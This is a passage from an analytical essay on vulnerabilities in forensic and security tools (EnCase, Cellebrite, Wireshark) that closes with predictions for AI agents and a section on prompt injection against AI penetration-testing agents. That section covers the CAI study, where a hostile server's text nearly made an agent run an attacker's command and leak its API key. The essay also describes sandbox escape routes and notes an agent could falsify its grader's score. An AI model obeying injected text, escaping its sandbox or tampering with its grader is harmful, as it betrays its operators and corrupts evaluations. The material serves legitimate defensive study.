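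Gill's confidence in training also met some doubt. In a forum thread, *Interesting article forensics software can be hacked*, an examiner who had taken EnCase courses said the only advice they remembered on the subject was to send Guidance any image that crashed the program. The examiner thought this was a good service but not much use on a short deadline.

iSEC's paper came out on the evening of 1 August. Alex Stamos of iSEC wrote the next day that version 2.09 of The Sleuth Kit had fixed its flaws and that version 6.7 of EnCase would deal with most of the others. The exception was a concern about the cryptography in EnCase Enterprise, the edition for examining computers over a network. Gill had said that iSEC's report identified no errors in the Enterprise process, though Gill was answering a draft. Dark Reading's *New research exploits vulnerabilities found in popular computer forensics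 tools* (2007) contrasted Carrier's finished patches with Guidance's long explanation, which "some might call" an excuse.

iSEC also criticised the industry more generally. It complained that vendors did not use the protections against memory attacks that operating systems already offered, according to eWEEK. In the DEF CON abstract, its researchers added that customers usually tested only whether a product copied evidence correctly when no attacker was present. Official testing had a similar aim, since Ridder describes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as checking that forensic tools do what their makers claim. Tests on ordinary disks can catch a program that miscounts files, but they would not reveal the looped folder.

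### EnCase nine years later

The security consultancy SEC Consult (2016) found that several manipulated disk images crashed EnCase Forensic Imager, Guidance's program for copying disks, and that the full EnCase Forensic suite was also affected. A suspect could therefore still crash an examiner's tool with a specially prepared disk, nine years after Guidance called such cases extremely remote.

SEC Consult also found a more serious flaw, in which a crafted image of ReiserFS, a Linux file system, could overwrite memory on the investigator's machine. The consultancy could not build a reliable attack in a reasonable time but thought someone else might manage to run code this way. This finding supports what iSEC could only call a possibility in 2007.

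SEC Consult described another flaw in Imager that did not affect the copy of the full suite it had. Guidance named the FBI, the CIA and London's Metropolitan Police among its customers, though SEC Consult did not know whether they used Imager. SEC Consult noted that some organisations examine disks on machines with no network connection. This stops hostile code from sending evidence out or spreading to other computers, but the code could still alter the disk copy or the report on that machine.

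### A file in a messaging app

In December 2020 the Israeli company Cellebrite, whose software many police forces use to copy data from phones, announced that it could extract messages from the encrypted messaging app Signal. The technique worked on unlocked phones in the examiner's possession. Signal mocked the announcement, pointing out that anyone holding such a phone could open the app and read the messages.

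Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, went further the following April. *Exploiting vulnerabilities in Cellebrite UFED and Physical Analyzer from an app's perspective* (moxie0, 2021) describes what he and his colleagues found in a Cellebrite kit. UFED backs up the phone to a Windows computer, and Physical Analyzer reads and displays the backup. Every app stores its data in its own way, so Cellebrite needs parsers for many formats, and each app's developers control what those parsers read.

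Marlinspike reported that a specially made file in any app could run any code on the examiner's computer when Cellebrite's software scanned the phone. That code could add or remove messages, photos or contacts in the report on that phone. It could do the same to every earlier and later report on the computer, without changing timestamps or causing a checksum to fail. (An AI agent that can reach its grader's files could falsify its score in much the same way.)

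In the demonstration, a short video, UFED reached the file and a message box appeared. This showed that the file could run code but not that it could alter a report. Altering one would probably take little more, because a program that can open a window on the examiner's computer can usually edit the examiner's files too. The claim about all earlier reports needs qualifying, though, because hostile code on one computer cannot change copies that lawyers already hold elsewhere. Comparing those copies with the altered reports would expose the changes.

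Marlinspike blamed neglect. The programs lacked standard protections against memory attacks, a problem iSEC had complained about in other forensic software 14 years earlier. They also included 2012 copies of FFmpeg, an open-source library that decodes audio and video, and Cellebrite had applied none of the more than 100 security updates released since then.

Marlinspike said that the old FFmpeg files were unrelated to the attack in the video, but they are evidence of how Cellebrite maintained its software. They could also have been dangerous, because old FFmpeg flaws are publicly documented and a phone may contain videos from people its owner barely knows. FireEye and Symantec had also neglected bundled open-source components.

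Physical Analyzer's installer also included two packages with Apple's digital signature, apparently taken from a 2018-era version of iTunes. Cellebrite used these packages to communicate with iPhones. Marlinspike doubted that Apple had given permission and said this might create a legal risk for Cellebrite and its customers.

### Signal's offer and its hint

Marlinspike withheld the details from Cellebrite but offered to share them if it told the companies responsible about every vulnerability it used to get into phones, "now and in the future". Cellebrite would have lost part of its business by accepting, because it relies on such flaws to open locked phones and manufacturers would fix any it reported.

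Marlinspike ended the post by announcing, as "completely unrelated" news, that future versions of Signal would occasionally download "aesthetically pleasing" files that the app never used. Only a small share of established accounts would receive them, and the files would vary over time. Readers could easily infer that some of these files would attack Cellebrite's software.

In *I Have a Lot to Say About Signal's Cellebrite Hack*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2021) objected to Signal's conditional offer to disclose the vulnerabilities and to its hint that it would place files on users' phones that could interfere with Cellebrite's software. Pfefferkorn, a lawyer writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, had done some consulting work for Signal. She noted that disclosure is not generally conditional and, as of May, knew of no sign that Cellebrite had accepted the offer. Deliberately damaging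 evidence is illegal, as is breaking into a police computer, and users could face serious trouble over files Signal had placed on their phones without asking. Pfefferkorn guessed that Signal was bluffing, but a reporter had told her they could not tell whether the passage about the files was a joke.

She also feared the political effect. Police can tolerate strong encryption on phones partly because products like Cellebrite's sometimes get around it. If courts stopped trusting those products, governments would have a stronger case for requiring deliberate weaknesses in everyone's encryption. Investigators of child sexual abuse also used Cellebrite heavily, so Signal's opponents could present the stunt as help for abusers.

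Despite this, Pfefferkorn considered the research a public service. Defence lawyers often struggle for years to inspect the software that produces evidence against their clients, whereas Signal had obtained a copy and taken it apart. Her criticism of the disclosure terms still seems right. Marlinspike had a fair complaint that Cellebrite keeps phone flaws secret, but by withholding the details of Cellebrite's own flaws, he also left defendants and crime victims dependent on software he knew was unsafe.

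### Cellebrite's update

In its first statement, quoted by Reuters (2021), Cellebrite said its employees continually audited and updated the software, but it did not directly address Marlinspike's claim. Less than a week after the post, Cellebrite sent customers an update, according to Vice. In the notice, reproduced by 9to5Mac, the company said new versions of UFED and Physical Analyzer addressed "a recently identified security vulnerability", but did not say whether it was the one Signal had described.

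The update restricted which of Cellebrite's products could perform one kind of iPhone extraction. 9to5Mac took this to mean that Physical Analyzer could no longer extract data from iPhones. Pfefferkorn thought that customers could back up an iPhone but do nothing with the data, until a Cellebrite user corrected her. One customer told Vice that the change looked like an attempt to reduce the number of ways an attacker could get in, rather than a "fix". That seems plausible, given that Cellebrite did not have Signal's details.

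Cellebrite said in a later statement, *Our mission remains clear*, that Signal had shown the problem in a "sterile environment" without many real-world safeguards. It called the update minor, said it had issued it within hours, and assured customers that its results were "forensically sound". Some safeguards, such as keeping the computer off the network, would limit an attack but would not stop hostile code from editing reports stored on the same computer.

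Cellebrite also said it had found no case of anyone exploiting the flaw in real use. Pfefferkorn pointed out that the company did not explain how it had checked. If Marlinspike was right that an attack could avoid leaving detectable changes, a search that found nothing is weak evidence that no one exploited the flaw.

An examiner using Cellebrite could limit the damage from a malicious file by processing each phone in a fresh virtual machine and moving the finished report elsewhere before starting the next. The file might still falsify the report on the phone it came from, but it would have to escape from the virtual machine to reach reports on other phones. Marlinspike overlooked this option when he wrote that until Cellebrite had repaired all its vulnerabilities, its customers' only remedy was to stop scanning phones.

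### The request for a new trial

Five days after Marlinspike's post, the defence lawyer Ramon Rozas asked a West Virginia court for a new trial for his client, whom a jury had convicted of robbery in March. According to Vice's *Lawyer Asks For New Trial After Cellebrite Vulnerability Discovery*, Rozas wrote that Cellebrite evidence had been crucial to the prosecution, and that any phone might have corrupted the device and all its reports. He wanted to examine the report and the device.

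Rozas removed his client's name from the copy he gave to Vice, but its wording matches the motion described in *State of West Virginia vs. Donna L. Wilfong* (2023). The trial court refused the request in July 2021, and the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia upheld that decision on 15 September 2023.

West Virginia courts generally grant a new trial on new evidence only if the request meets five conditions, and the judges found that Rozas's request failed at least two. He needed a sworn statement describing the evidence and how the defence had found it. He had attached a printout of what the judges called "an Internet blog entry of unapparent origin", and he offered nothing further at the hearing. The judges also saw no indication that the post was material to this robbery case.

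We can learn little from this ruling about whether Cellebrite's software was reliable, because nobody gave the court evidence on the question. A sworn statement from a security researcher who had examined the actual device might have changed the hearing, though perhaps not the result.

The judges also approved the way prosecutors had presented the phone's contents. The prosecution had named its computer engineer as an expert too late, so the trial judge let him describe only connecting the phone, running the software and reading from its report. The engineer said that officers straight out of the academy could learn to use the program with no technical ability, which made his testimony easier to admit. But a witness who only runs the program cannot tell a jury how its parsers work or what a malformed file might do to them.

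### From a possible flaw to proof of tampering

Pfefferkorn predicted in 2021 that such requests would fail. Demonstrating that a file could alter a report does not show that anyone planted such a file, or that it altered the report in question. Megan Graham of Berkeley's law school made the same point in ABA Journal's *Lawyer seeks new trial based on alleged cybersecurity flaws in phone-cracking product*, saying that a convicted defendant would have to show that someone else had found the flaw and exploited it at the time.

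Another reason to doubt most such claims is that the person best placed to put a malicious file on a phone is its owner, who would hardly use it to add incriminating messages. If a defendant was falsely incriminated, the file was usually someone else's, perhaps from a phone that the same computer had scanned earlier. A guilty owner has a much stronger motive to make evidence disappear. Defendants would not ask for a new trial over missing evidence, so court cases are a poor way to find out how often this happens.

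Under Pfefferkorn's standard, defendants need some sign of corruption before a judge will take the challenge seriously, but they may need access to the machine to find one. She thought defendants whose cases were still open had a better chance of getting that access than those already convicted.

Even proof that phone data was corrupted might not overturn a conviction. Courts ask whether the jury would probably have convicted without the bad evidence, and Pfefferkorn thought that phone data was rarely decisive. In the West Virginia case, for example, two people had recognised the defendant in a still from the pharmacy's surveillance video.

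Prosecutors can also check a disputed report. Pfefferkorn suggested extracting the phone again with another company's software and comparing the results. An officer who had looked through the phone after its owner unlocked it for the police could also confirm what was there. Examiners had also recommended using a second tool in 2007, but one of those examiners had found bugs that affected several products.

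Competing forensic tools can have the same vulnerability because they share a component. SANS's *Arbitrary code execution on examiner systems via file format vulnerabilities* describes how researchers demonstrated an exploitable flaw in code common to EnCase and its competitor FTK. The presenters did not name the component, but viewers concluded that it was Outside In, a library that displays many file types. Two products that use the same library may make the same mistake, so their agreement is strong evidence only if they read the disputed data with different code. A second extraction used to check the first should also start from the phone and run on another computer, in case hostile code has already changed the first copy.

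This check is possible only while someone still has the phone. In one prosecution over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the government offered to return a defendant's phone if he agreed that its copies were accurate and made by reliable methods. Prosecutors planned to use his Signal messages, which they said they could not obtain elsewhere. emptywheel's *The Cellebrite Wars* notes that the government generally asked defendants for such agreements, so this was not a special response to Marlinspike's post. The defence wanted its own experts to examine the phone, but the defendant would have had to vouch for the copies before those experts could compare them with the original.

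## Why the tools stayed weak, and what that predicts

People have blamed flaws like these on obscure file formats, unsafe programming languages, excessive privileges, neglected third-party code, small volunteer teams, undiscerning buyers and users who think of themselves as attackers. Each explanation fits only some of the cases. The cases can't show statistically which explanations are right, because nearly all of them come from tools in which somebody found a flaw. A proper test would also need a matching set of sound tools.

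Nmap and the Nmap Online website are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Nmap passed the 2020 test of hostile replies, while the website failed it. Both read the same formats with the same code, so the difference must come from what the website did with the results.

### Formats and languages

Obscure file formats are a good explanation for why IDA Pro stayed vulnerable. The 12 flaws Jurczyk found were in parsers that few people had reason to test, such as the one for Symbian phone programs. But obscurity doesn't explain the weakness in Metasploit Pro. An attacker could take it over through the HTTP Server header, which identifies a web server's software and is one of the most familiar fields on the internet.

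The amount of exposed code may matter more than its obscurity. In *Security*, a page of advice for users, Wireshark's developers write that most programs read outside data in only a few places, where reviewers can concentrate. Nearly all of Wireshark reads outside data, including more than 2.5 million lines of dissectors. The developers say automated inspections found a much lower rate of defects than in other well-known open-source programs, but that most of Wireshark's defects are security flaws. If so, its programmers are no more careless than others, but more of their mistakes are vulnerabilities because so much of the code reads outside data.

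According to the page, C is also to blame. The developers chose it for speed and because it was available on every system they support. Witty's overflow supports this explanation, but the FireEye appliance counts against it, because JODE was a Java program and ran hostile code without any memory error.

Researchers in language-theoretic security, or LangSec, look for the cause in the input itself. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) treats a program's valid inputs as a language and the code that checks them as a recogniser. Some languages need a more powerful recogniser than others. A very simple machine can check that a field contains only digits, but checking brackets nested to any depth requires a machine that can track which ones are still open. A format in which one value gives the length of another needs a still more powerful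 recogniser, and most network protocols have such length fields. The hardest formats to check are those that can contain programs, such as PDF. No general procedure can decide whether every such input is valid, for the same reason that none can predict whether every program will eventually stop.

Sassaman and colleagues concluded that testing will never find all the bugs in formats of that last kind. They also argued that when two programs must read the same message identically, no general method can confirm that their parsers agree on every input beyond a fairly modest level of complexity. An intrusion detector that reads traffic differently from the computer it protects will miss attacks, and they warned that it may also make things worse by "adding exploitable bugs of its own". The Witty worm had already exploited such a bug to attack ISS's customers.

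Parsers still differ in ways that matter to analysts. Justin Applegate and Andreas Kellas (LangSec workshop abstracts, 2026) compared three implementations of Python's pickle format and found 14 discrepancies. Four of these could let a malicious file past scanners like those that Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, runs on uploads.

The theory explains less about the simplest flaws. Checking a nickname against a 512-byte limit is trivial, but ISS's programmers left the check out. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, offers a more practical explanation. It attributes such omissions to "shotgun parsing", in which programmers scatter checks through the code that processes the data and hope that one of them catches each bad value. Cobalt Strike's server had this problem in 2016, when it cleaned a file's path but not the address that became part of the same path.

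Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from January 2015 to June 2016. They estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them. Thirteen seemed mainly due to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing input that the program should have rejected. The researchers were judging their own method, so the estimate may be too high. The result is still striking because one might expect most vulnerabilities in an encryption library to come from mistakes in the encryption.

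The LangSec remedy is to define valid input exactly, check all of it before doing anything else, and reject whatever doesn't conform. A web server can do this, but an examiner can't refuse a suspect's damaged disk, and an engineer may have opened Wireshark because a device is sending malformed packets. A tool could show the malformed part as raw bytes, but users generally want as much of it interpreted as possible. This need to interpret malformed input seems the best reason to expect analysts' tools to remain weaker than other programs that read the same formats.

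Adversaries also make the job harder on purpose. *Using Malware Self-Defence Mechanism to Harden Defence and Remediation Tools* (2018) summarises earlier work by Xue, who attributed the complexity of antivirus engines to the complexity of the malware they have to defeat. Every new packer gives vendors a reason to write another unpacker. Xue recommended security audits and fuzzing, which find flaws in the unpackers but don't reduce the number of unpackers.

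### Privileges, borrowed code and small teams

A tool's privileges mostly determine how much damage a flaw in it can do. The Witty worm could overwrite disks because BlackICE ran with SYSTEM rights. But radare2 ran under an ordinary account and was still vulnerable to code execution, so running BlackICE with fewer privileges would not have removed its flaw.

Privileges do create one class of flaw, which lets an attacker gain more rights on a computer. Such an attack works only through a program that has more rights than the attacker. TechRadar's *Almost every major anti-malware product has some kind of security flaw* reports that the security firm CyberArk tested products from ten vendors, including Kaspersky, McAfee and Microsoft, and found that all of them could help an attacker in this way. The RedSun exploit for Microsoft Defender was another example.

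The p7zip flaw in FireEye's appliance and many of Symantec's flaws came from borrowed components. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Products Riddled with Bugs* reports that 11 of the 46 products with the most vulnerabilities between August and October 2016 were security products. The research came from Flexera, which sells software for tracking such components and partly blamed open-source code that developers reused without checking. Flexera's method also magnifies the effect of shared code, because one flaw in a popular library can count against every product that includes it.

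Borrowed code doesn't explain every flaw, since Cobalt Strike's 2016 flaw came from its own code mishandling an address. Borrowing code also isn't necessarily a mistake. Cellebrite would have been safer if it had updated its old copy of FFmpeg, but probably less safe if it had written its own video decoder.

Small teams don't explain all of these cases well. The explanation fits the command-and-control frameworks Ninja and SHAD0W, whose developers never answered the researcher who found flaws in them. But Symantec was one of the largest security companies in the world when it was unpacking malware in the Windows kernel, and radare2's volunteers fixed a critical flaw in two hours. Wireshark has had hundreds of contributors, and its developers list the contributors' uneven experience, from networking specialists to novices, as a source of bugs. The additional contributors brought more dissectors.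 According to Wireshark's development notes, outside researchers had done informal reviews, but nobody had done a comprehensive one.

### Buyers and users

The economist George Akerlof explained in 1970 how bad used cars can drive out good ones. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer a price for an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, buyers offer less, and more owners of better cars decide not to sell.

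Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, argued that security products sell in the same way. Good design takes longer, costs more and limits features, but buyers can't see it. More than a hundred firewalls competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and those that won were easy to set up and didn't annoy people. Reviewers compared speed, or the number of attacks a detector could recognise, because those were easy to measure.

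Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, agreed that buyers can't judge security but saw no reason to think sellers can either. A buyer can test a gate by kicking it, but nobody can test a burglar alarm against the burglar who will actually come. Because neither side is well informed, companies buy what other companies buy, partly to avoid blame afterwards.

Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. According to the post, that result fits either view. Wireshark's record supports Grigg's view, since its developers had access to all the code and still missed well over a hundred flaws that were found in 2026.

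A message on the Wireshark mailing list (2011) shows how little a careful buyer could learn. Con Edison, a New York utility, asked in August and again in September about common software errors, as part of an assessment of programs it used or was considering. The reply listed automated tests for insecure functions, fuzzing, and the use of a separate program for packet capture. Those are sensible measures, but Con Edison could not learn from the list how many flaws were left.

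The economic explanation fits EnCase because, according to iSEC, customers seldom tested how well forensic products withstood an attacker. IDA Pro is harder to explain this way, because its customers include people who find vulnerabilities for a living, and they kept using it even though Jurczyk found flaws in it easily. Ghidra and radare2 are free and open source, so price competition can't be what weakened them.

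The last explanation, that people who attack for a living forget that they can be attacked, accounts for only some of the failures. The clearest case is the Metasploit module for Distributed Ruby, which used a dangerous library to talk to its target. But antivirus products also failed, even though their developers knew that the files they scanned could be hostile.

A narrower version fits better. Developers often defended the place where they expected hostile data and overlooked another place where it arrived. FireEye overlooked static analysis, and Ghidra's developers overlooked the client. In most of the serious cases, a tool acted on an adversary's data with rights the adversary lacked, at a point its developers weren't guarding. Unsafe languages also made overflows possible, and neglected libraries and absent maintainers let flaws survive longer.

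### What the counts can show

In *Security Software*, Brian Martin, writing as Jericho, counted 22,388 flaws in security software by 22 April 2026. They made up 5.01% of all flaws in VulnDB, a vulnerability database. A talk in June 2014 had put the share at 2%. A reader might conclude that security software has become much worse.

Jericho doesn't think so. Somebody has to label each product as security software, and over two decades dozens of analysts missed many products. A recent audit of old entries added the missing labels.

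The published figures support this account. Between 13 October 2025 and 1 January 2026, the number of flaws labelled as in security software rose by 4,802, while the percentages imply that the whole database grew by only about 11,000 entries. Without relabelling, about two-fifths of the new entries would have to be flaws in security software. The starting point is also uncertain, because Jericho remembers usually quoting about 3.5% in the years around 2014.

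Jericho considers 5.01% a minimum, since the audit can't have found every obscure product. The audit also counts only software whose sole purpose is security, so it leaves out the firewall built into Linux. It may also leave out Wireshark and Ghidra, which help people investigate attacks but don't protect anything.

Even a perfect count of flaws couldn't show that security software is worse than other software without a count of the programs. Suppose a database holds 2,000 flaws in 1,000 programs, and 100 of the flaws, or 5%, are in security programs. If there are 20 security programs, they average five flaws each, while the other programs average about two. If there are 100, they average one flaw each and the others still average about two, so the same 5% would make security software look better instead of worse. Neither Jericho's figures nor the Flexera result includes the number of programs.

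Counting programs wouldn't be enough either, because the number of recorded flaws also depends on how hard people look, as Wireshark's jump in 2026 showed. The security company F5 (2023) pointed out that CVEs count published vulnerabilities, so a rise may mean that vendors are making more mistakes, finding more of them, or both. An outside tally, stack.watch's *Wireshark Wireshark* (2026), shows that the average severity of Wireshark's flaws fell from 6.5 out of ten in 2025 to 5.5 this year, which suggests that the extra searching mostly found less severe flaws.

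AI did some of that searching. Wireshark's *IEEE 802.11 protocol dissector crash* (2026), a July notice about the Wi-Fi dissector, credits the discovery to the AI model Claude and the security firm Ada Logics. Wireshark's notice (2026) for a talk by Combs that month refers to an "AI vulnerability storm" across the software world.

### The sceptical case

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that it matters much, because most of Wireshark's recorded flaws only make it crash or hang, including nearly all those stack.watch lists for November. Many of the others need someone to open a file or click a link. Careful analysts can also follow Wireshark's advice to capture traffic with a small program, then examine the file under a limited account or on a dedicated machine.

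Few attacks on these tools are known. Jurczyk and Calif demonstrated the disassembler flaws they published but reported no victims. In August 2025, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* listed flaws in products from the security vendors Sophos, Symantec, Trend Micro and WatchGuard, but none in Wireshark.

Wireshark's clean record could easily be luck, because attackers exploit very few of the flaws in any kind of software before a fix exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Jericho's figures imply that VulnDB grew by about 48,000 entries that year, or more than 500 for each exploited zero-day. At that rate, a program with 149 flaws a year, the number of advisories Wireshark has issued so far in 2026, would have one exploited zero-day every three or four years. This estimate is crude, partly because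 databases also add old flaws.

Requiring user action is also a weak safeguard when the user's job is to open strange files. Analyzing a malicious file on a disposable machine doesn't stop it from falsifying the finding.

Even so, the sceptic seems mostly right about programs that people start by hand on their own computers. The confirmed attacks have mainly hit software that runs unattended, such as BlackICE, Cobalt Strike's server and the FortiSandbox appliance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero‑Day Attacks on Enterprise Software Reach Record High, Google Warns* explains that security appliances appeal to attackers because they often sit at the edge of a network, where defenders may overlook them, and can give an intruder access to everything behind them. An AI agent that reads hostile text unattended has more in common with these appliances than with Ghidra on an analyst's laptop.

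### How the vendors responded

| Vendor and year | Speed | Legal pressure | Bounty | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, 2004 | Next day | None reported | None reported | Single fix |
| Guidance Software, 2007 | Most fixes left to a later version | None reported | None reported | Workarounds, then fixes |
| Hex-Rays, 2014 | Nine days | None reported | $3,000 per critical flaw | Single fixes; declined two |
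| Cuckoo, 2014 | Hours | None reported | None reported | Single fix |
| FireEye, to ERNW, 2015 | Nearly three weeks to first reply | Cease-and-desist letter, injunction | None reported | Single fixes |
| FireEye, to Google, 2015 | Two days | None reported | None reported | Single fix |
| Cobalt Strike, 2016 | Same day | None reported | None reported | Single fix, then redesigned file storage |
| Microsoft Defender, 2017–18 | Two days | None reported | None reported | Single fix, then a sandbox, off by default |
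| Rapid7, Metasploit Pro, 2020 | Replied within two days | None reported | None reported | Single fix, then checks of other products |
| Cellebrite, 2021 | Under a week | None reported | None reported | Restricted one feature |
| radare2, 2026 | Two hours | None reported | None reported | Single fix; missed the next field |
| NSA, Ghidra client, 2026 | Weeks after publication | None reported | None reported | Filters on both client and server |

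Most vendors responded quickly, but few changed a tool's design. The larger changes tended to follow attacks or public disclosures rather than private reports. Cobalt Strike redesigned its file storage after someone attacked a customer's server, Microsoft built its sandbox after a series of public findings, and the NSA added filters to Ghidra after Calif published working attack code. Wireshark separated packet capture from the rest of the program after years of published flaws in its dissectors. It isn't in the table because this change, its main one, was not a response to a single report.

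Schneier's argument helps explain this. Customers can see how many days a patch took, but they can't easily see whether a parser still runs with too many rights, so a vendor gets more credit for patching quickly than for redesigning the tool. Bounties do little to change this. Hex-Rays had been paying for reports of individual flaws since at least 2011, which probably made disclosure friendlier, but researchers were still finding memory errors in IDA Pro in 2026.

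FireEye is the only one of these vendors known to have gone to court. That did little to keep its product's design secret, because Google described much of the architecture three months later.

### Six predictions for AI agents

LangSec researchers have started applying their ideas to AI. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono point out that an application often parses a model's output and passes it to a database or another program, so an attacker who influences the model can send hostile input to both the parser and the software that receives the parsed output. Four of the five start-up founders they surveyed used structured output or specialised languages, and one had written a custom parser for it. They recommend verified parsers and sandboxes that are on by default. Another project in the LangSec abstracts restricts messages between agents to a language simple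 enough for a program to check completely.

These remedies suit data with a fixed structure. No grammar separates safe English from unsafe English, and a penetration-testing agent has to read whatever its target sends. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that markers around untrusted text are useful but don't create "a hard security boundary". *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection can't be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without enforcing a separation. Developers can still limit what an agent can do after it reads hostile text.

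If analysts' tools were vulnerable mainly because they handled an adversary's data with unguarded authority, rather than because they were written in unsafe languages, the predictions below should hold. Some of the relevant cases have already happened, so the predictions are partly about what the public record contains. The thresholds are rough, but they make each prediction falsifiable.

1. **Supporting components will give way before the main barrier.** When an agent gets out of its sandbox, it will usually go through a proxy, a shared folder, an open network route or a working password that someone left in reach. FireEye's helper programs and Cuckoo's upload channel failed in this way. The prediction is wrong if half or more of the public cases with a known route involve a flaw in the virtual machine or container itself.

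2. **Memory corruption will be a minority problem.** It will account for fewer than a quarter of the code-execution flaws that people publish in agent software and evaluation harnesses. Most of the rest will involve commands built from untrusted text, unsafe loading of stored objects, or files written outside their folder.

3. **Filtering the target's text won't protect a penetration-testing agent for long.** If the agent can run commands on the tester's machine, someone who controls the target will get it to run theirs. One such agent would refute this by keeping its full rights and surviving a year of public attempts by people who know its defences.

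4. **False passes will cluster where the agent can change what the grader reads.** Cellebrite's reports were vulnerable because hostile code could reach the computer that stored them. This prediction fails if audits find false passes just as often when the grader runs on a separate machine and collects its own evidence.

5. **First repairs will be too narrow.** In at least a third of the agent projects that fix a serious flaw, someone will publish another of the same class in a neighbouring field or channel within a year. It took two days for radare2 and a few weeks for Cobalt Strike.

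6. **Demonstrations will outnumber confirmed attacks by at least ten to one until the end of 2027.** This is what the sceptic would expect from the history of disassemblers and packet analysers. It is also the prediction most likely to fail, because agents work unattended and no attacker has to wait for an analyst to open a file.

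## AI penetration-testing agents and prompt injection

An AI penetration-testing agent uses a language model to read a server's replies and choose the next command, as a human tester would. The program around the model gives it a set of tools and a goal, such as gaining administrator rights on a server. The model writes a command, and the program runs it and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes again. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time or money.

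*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) describes about twenty such systems. Some split the work among several models, with one planning while others scan or attack. In PentestGPT, an early example, a person checks each command before it runs, but several others run commands without this check.

### From a server's reply to a command

A scanned server could take over Metasploit Pro only because the tool's developers had failed to sanitize the text it displayed. A target can take over an AI agent without any such mistake, because the agent is designed to choose its commands based on the target's replies. If the target's owner writes text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection), the agent may run the owner's command with the tester's permissions.

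T Y and Nath point out that developers built most existing safeguards for chatbots, on the assumption that a person is supervising, the input comes from a trusted source and the output is only text. None of these assumptions holds for an agent that works alone, reads an adversary's replies and runs what it writes.

A model receives everything as one long sequence, in which labels mark what came from the user, what came from a tool and what the model wrote itself. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions and to treat a tool's output only as information, which gives some protection against prompt injection. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure of this separation between instructions and information "instruction boundary collapse".

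Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels matter inside a model. They put the same ordinary web text under each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the text never changed, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then labelled an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, as coming from the user. The classifier still gave the reasoning an average 85% chance of being the model's own, the same as when the labels were correct, which showed that the style of the text had outweighed its label.

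Better labels would help a penetration-testing agent less than they would help most agents, because it has to act on what the target sends. If a file on the server contains a password, a good tester tries it, so an agent that ignored every suggestion in the target's text would be safe from prompt injection but unable to do its job.

### The Cybersecurity AI study

Cybersecurity AI (CAI) is an open-source framework for agents that look for and exploit vulnerabilities. Oracle's Per Mannermaa Rynning discovered that a hostile server could make a CAI agent follow the server's instructions, and reported the flaw to the developers. In August 2025, Rynning and Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who works on the framework at Alias Robotics, published a study of it.

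In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) told an AI penetration-testing agent to examine a web server they controlled. The server's first reply was ordinary, but the next page the agent fetched contained a prompt injection, and the agent treated the attacker's command as part of a vulnerability it had found. Running the command would have given the server's owner control of the tester's machine, so the researchers stopped the agent just before it ran the command. The whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. In another version, the agent sent its own settings to the server, including the key to its AI service.

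CAI already labeled server replies as data. The researchers thought the model had treated this label as a sign that the content was trustworthy, but they didn't look inside the model to check. The result from Ye and colleagues suggests a simpler explanation, that a label influences the model less than the style of the text beneath it does.

The study tested 14 variants of the attack ten times each. Of the 140 attempts, 128 (91%) succeeded. The least effective variant worked seven times out of ten. The paper also reports a 100% success rate, because every variant worked at least once.

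Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning then described a defence with four layers:

- Commands run in a container, an isolated environment that the software resets after each session.
- A filter looks for signs of injection in web replies before the model reads them, and marks the remaining replies as data.
- The framework refuses to save certain kinds of suspicious script.
- Further checks, some of them by an AI model, examine what goes into the agent and what it tries to do.

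With these in place, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. The checks added about 12 milliseconds of delay.

This is good evidence that an unprotected CAI agent was easy to hijack, but much weaker evidence that the defence is sound. The researchers already had the attacks when they wrote the rules, and one rule matched wording from the attacks. Repeating a variant ten times is also little evidence of how the defence handles other variants. Even if the 14 variants had been a random sample of all possible attacks, blocking every one would be consistent with nearly a fifth of attacks getting through. An attacker who has read the rules would probably succeed more often than that.

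One of the researchers builds the framework, and nobody outside the team tested the repair. The paper also doesn't show how much each layer contributed, which matters because a container only limits what happens after a model obeys an injection. Users can also switch the filters off.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning acknowledge that their defence blocks attacks without removing the underlying weakness, and that each new model ability may open a way around it. They also conclude that current AI security agents are unsafe without such defences, but they tested only one framework, CAI, which isn't enough to establish that. However, the weakness isn't specific to CAI, and other researchers hijacked three other tools the same year.

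### How well models resist

Ye and colleagues also measured resistance to prompt injection in an agent that could run commands and read a file of secrets. They asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection, and counted how often it sent the secrets to an outside server. They tested OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and its smaller versions. Familiar kinds of injection worked 0–2% of the time, except on one small open model, where they worked 26% of the time. An injection that imitated the model's own reasoning worked 56–70% of the time.

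In another test, the researchers rewrote the false reasoning in a different style but kept its argument, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They concluded that the models had mostly learned to recognise known attacks instead of keeping track of who was speaking. They also cite earlier work in which human attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests.

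These models date from 2025. Newer ones may resist this attack well, especially since it is now public and developers can train on it. But a good score on published attacks is weak evidence of how a model will handle a new one.

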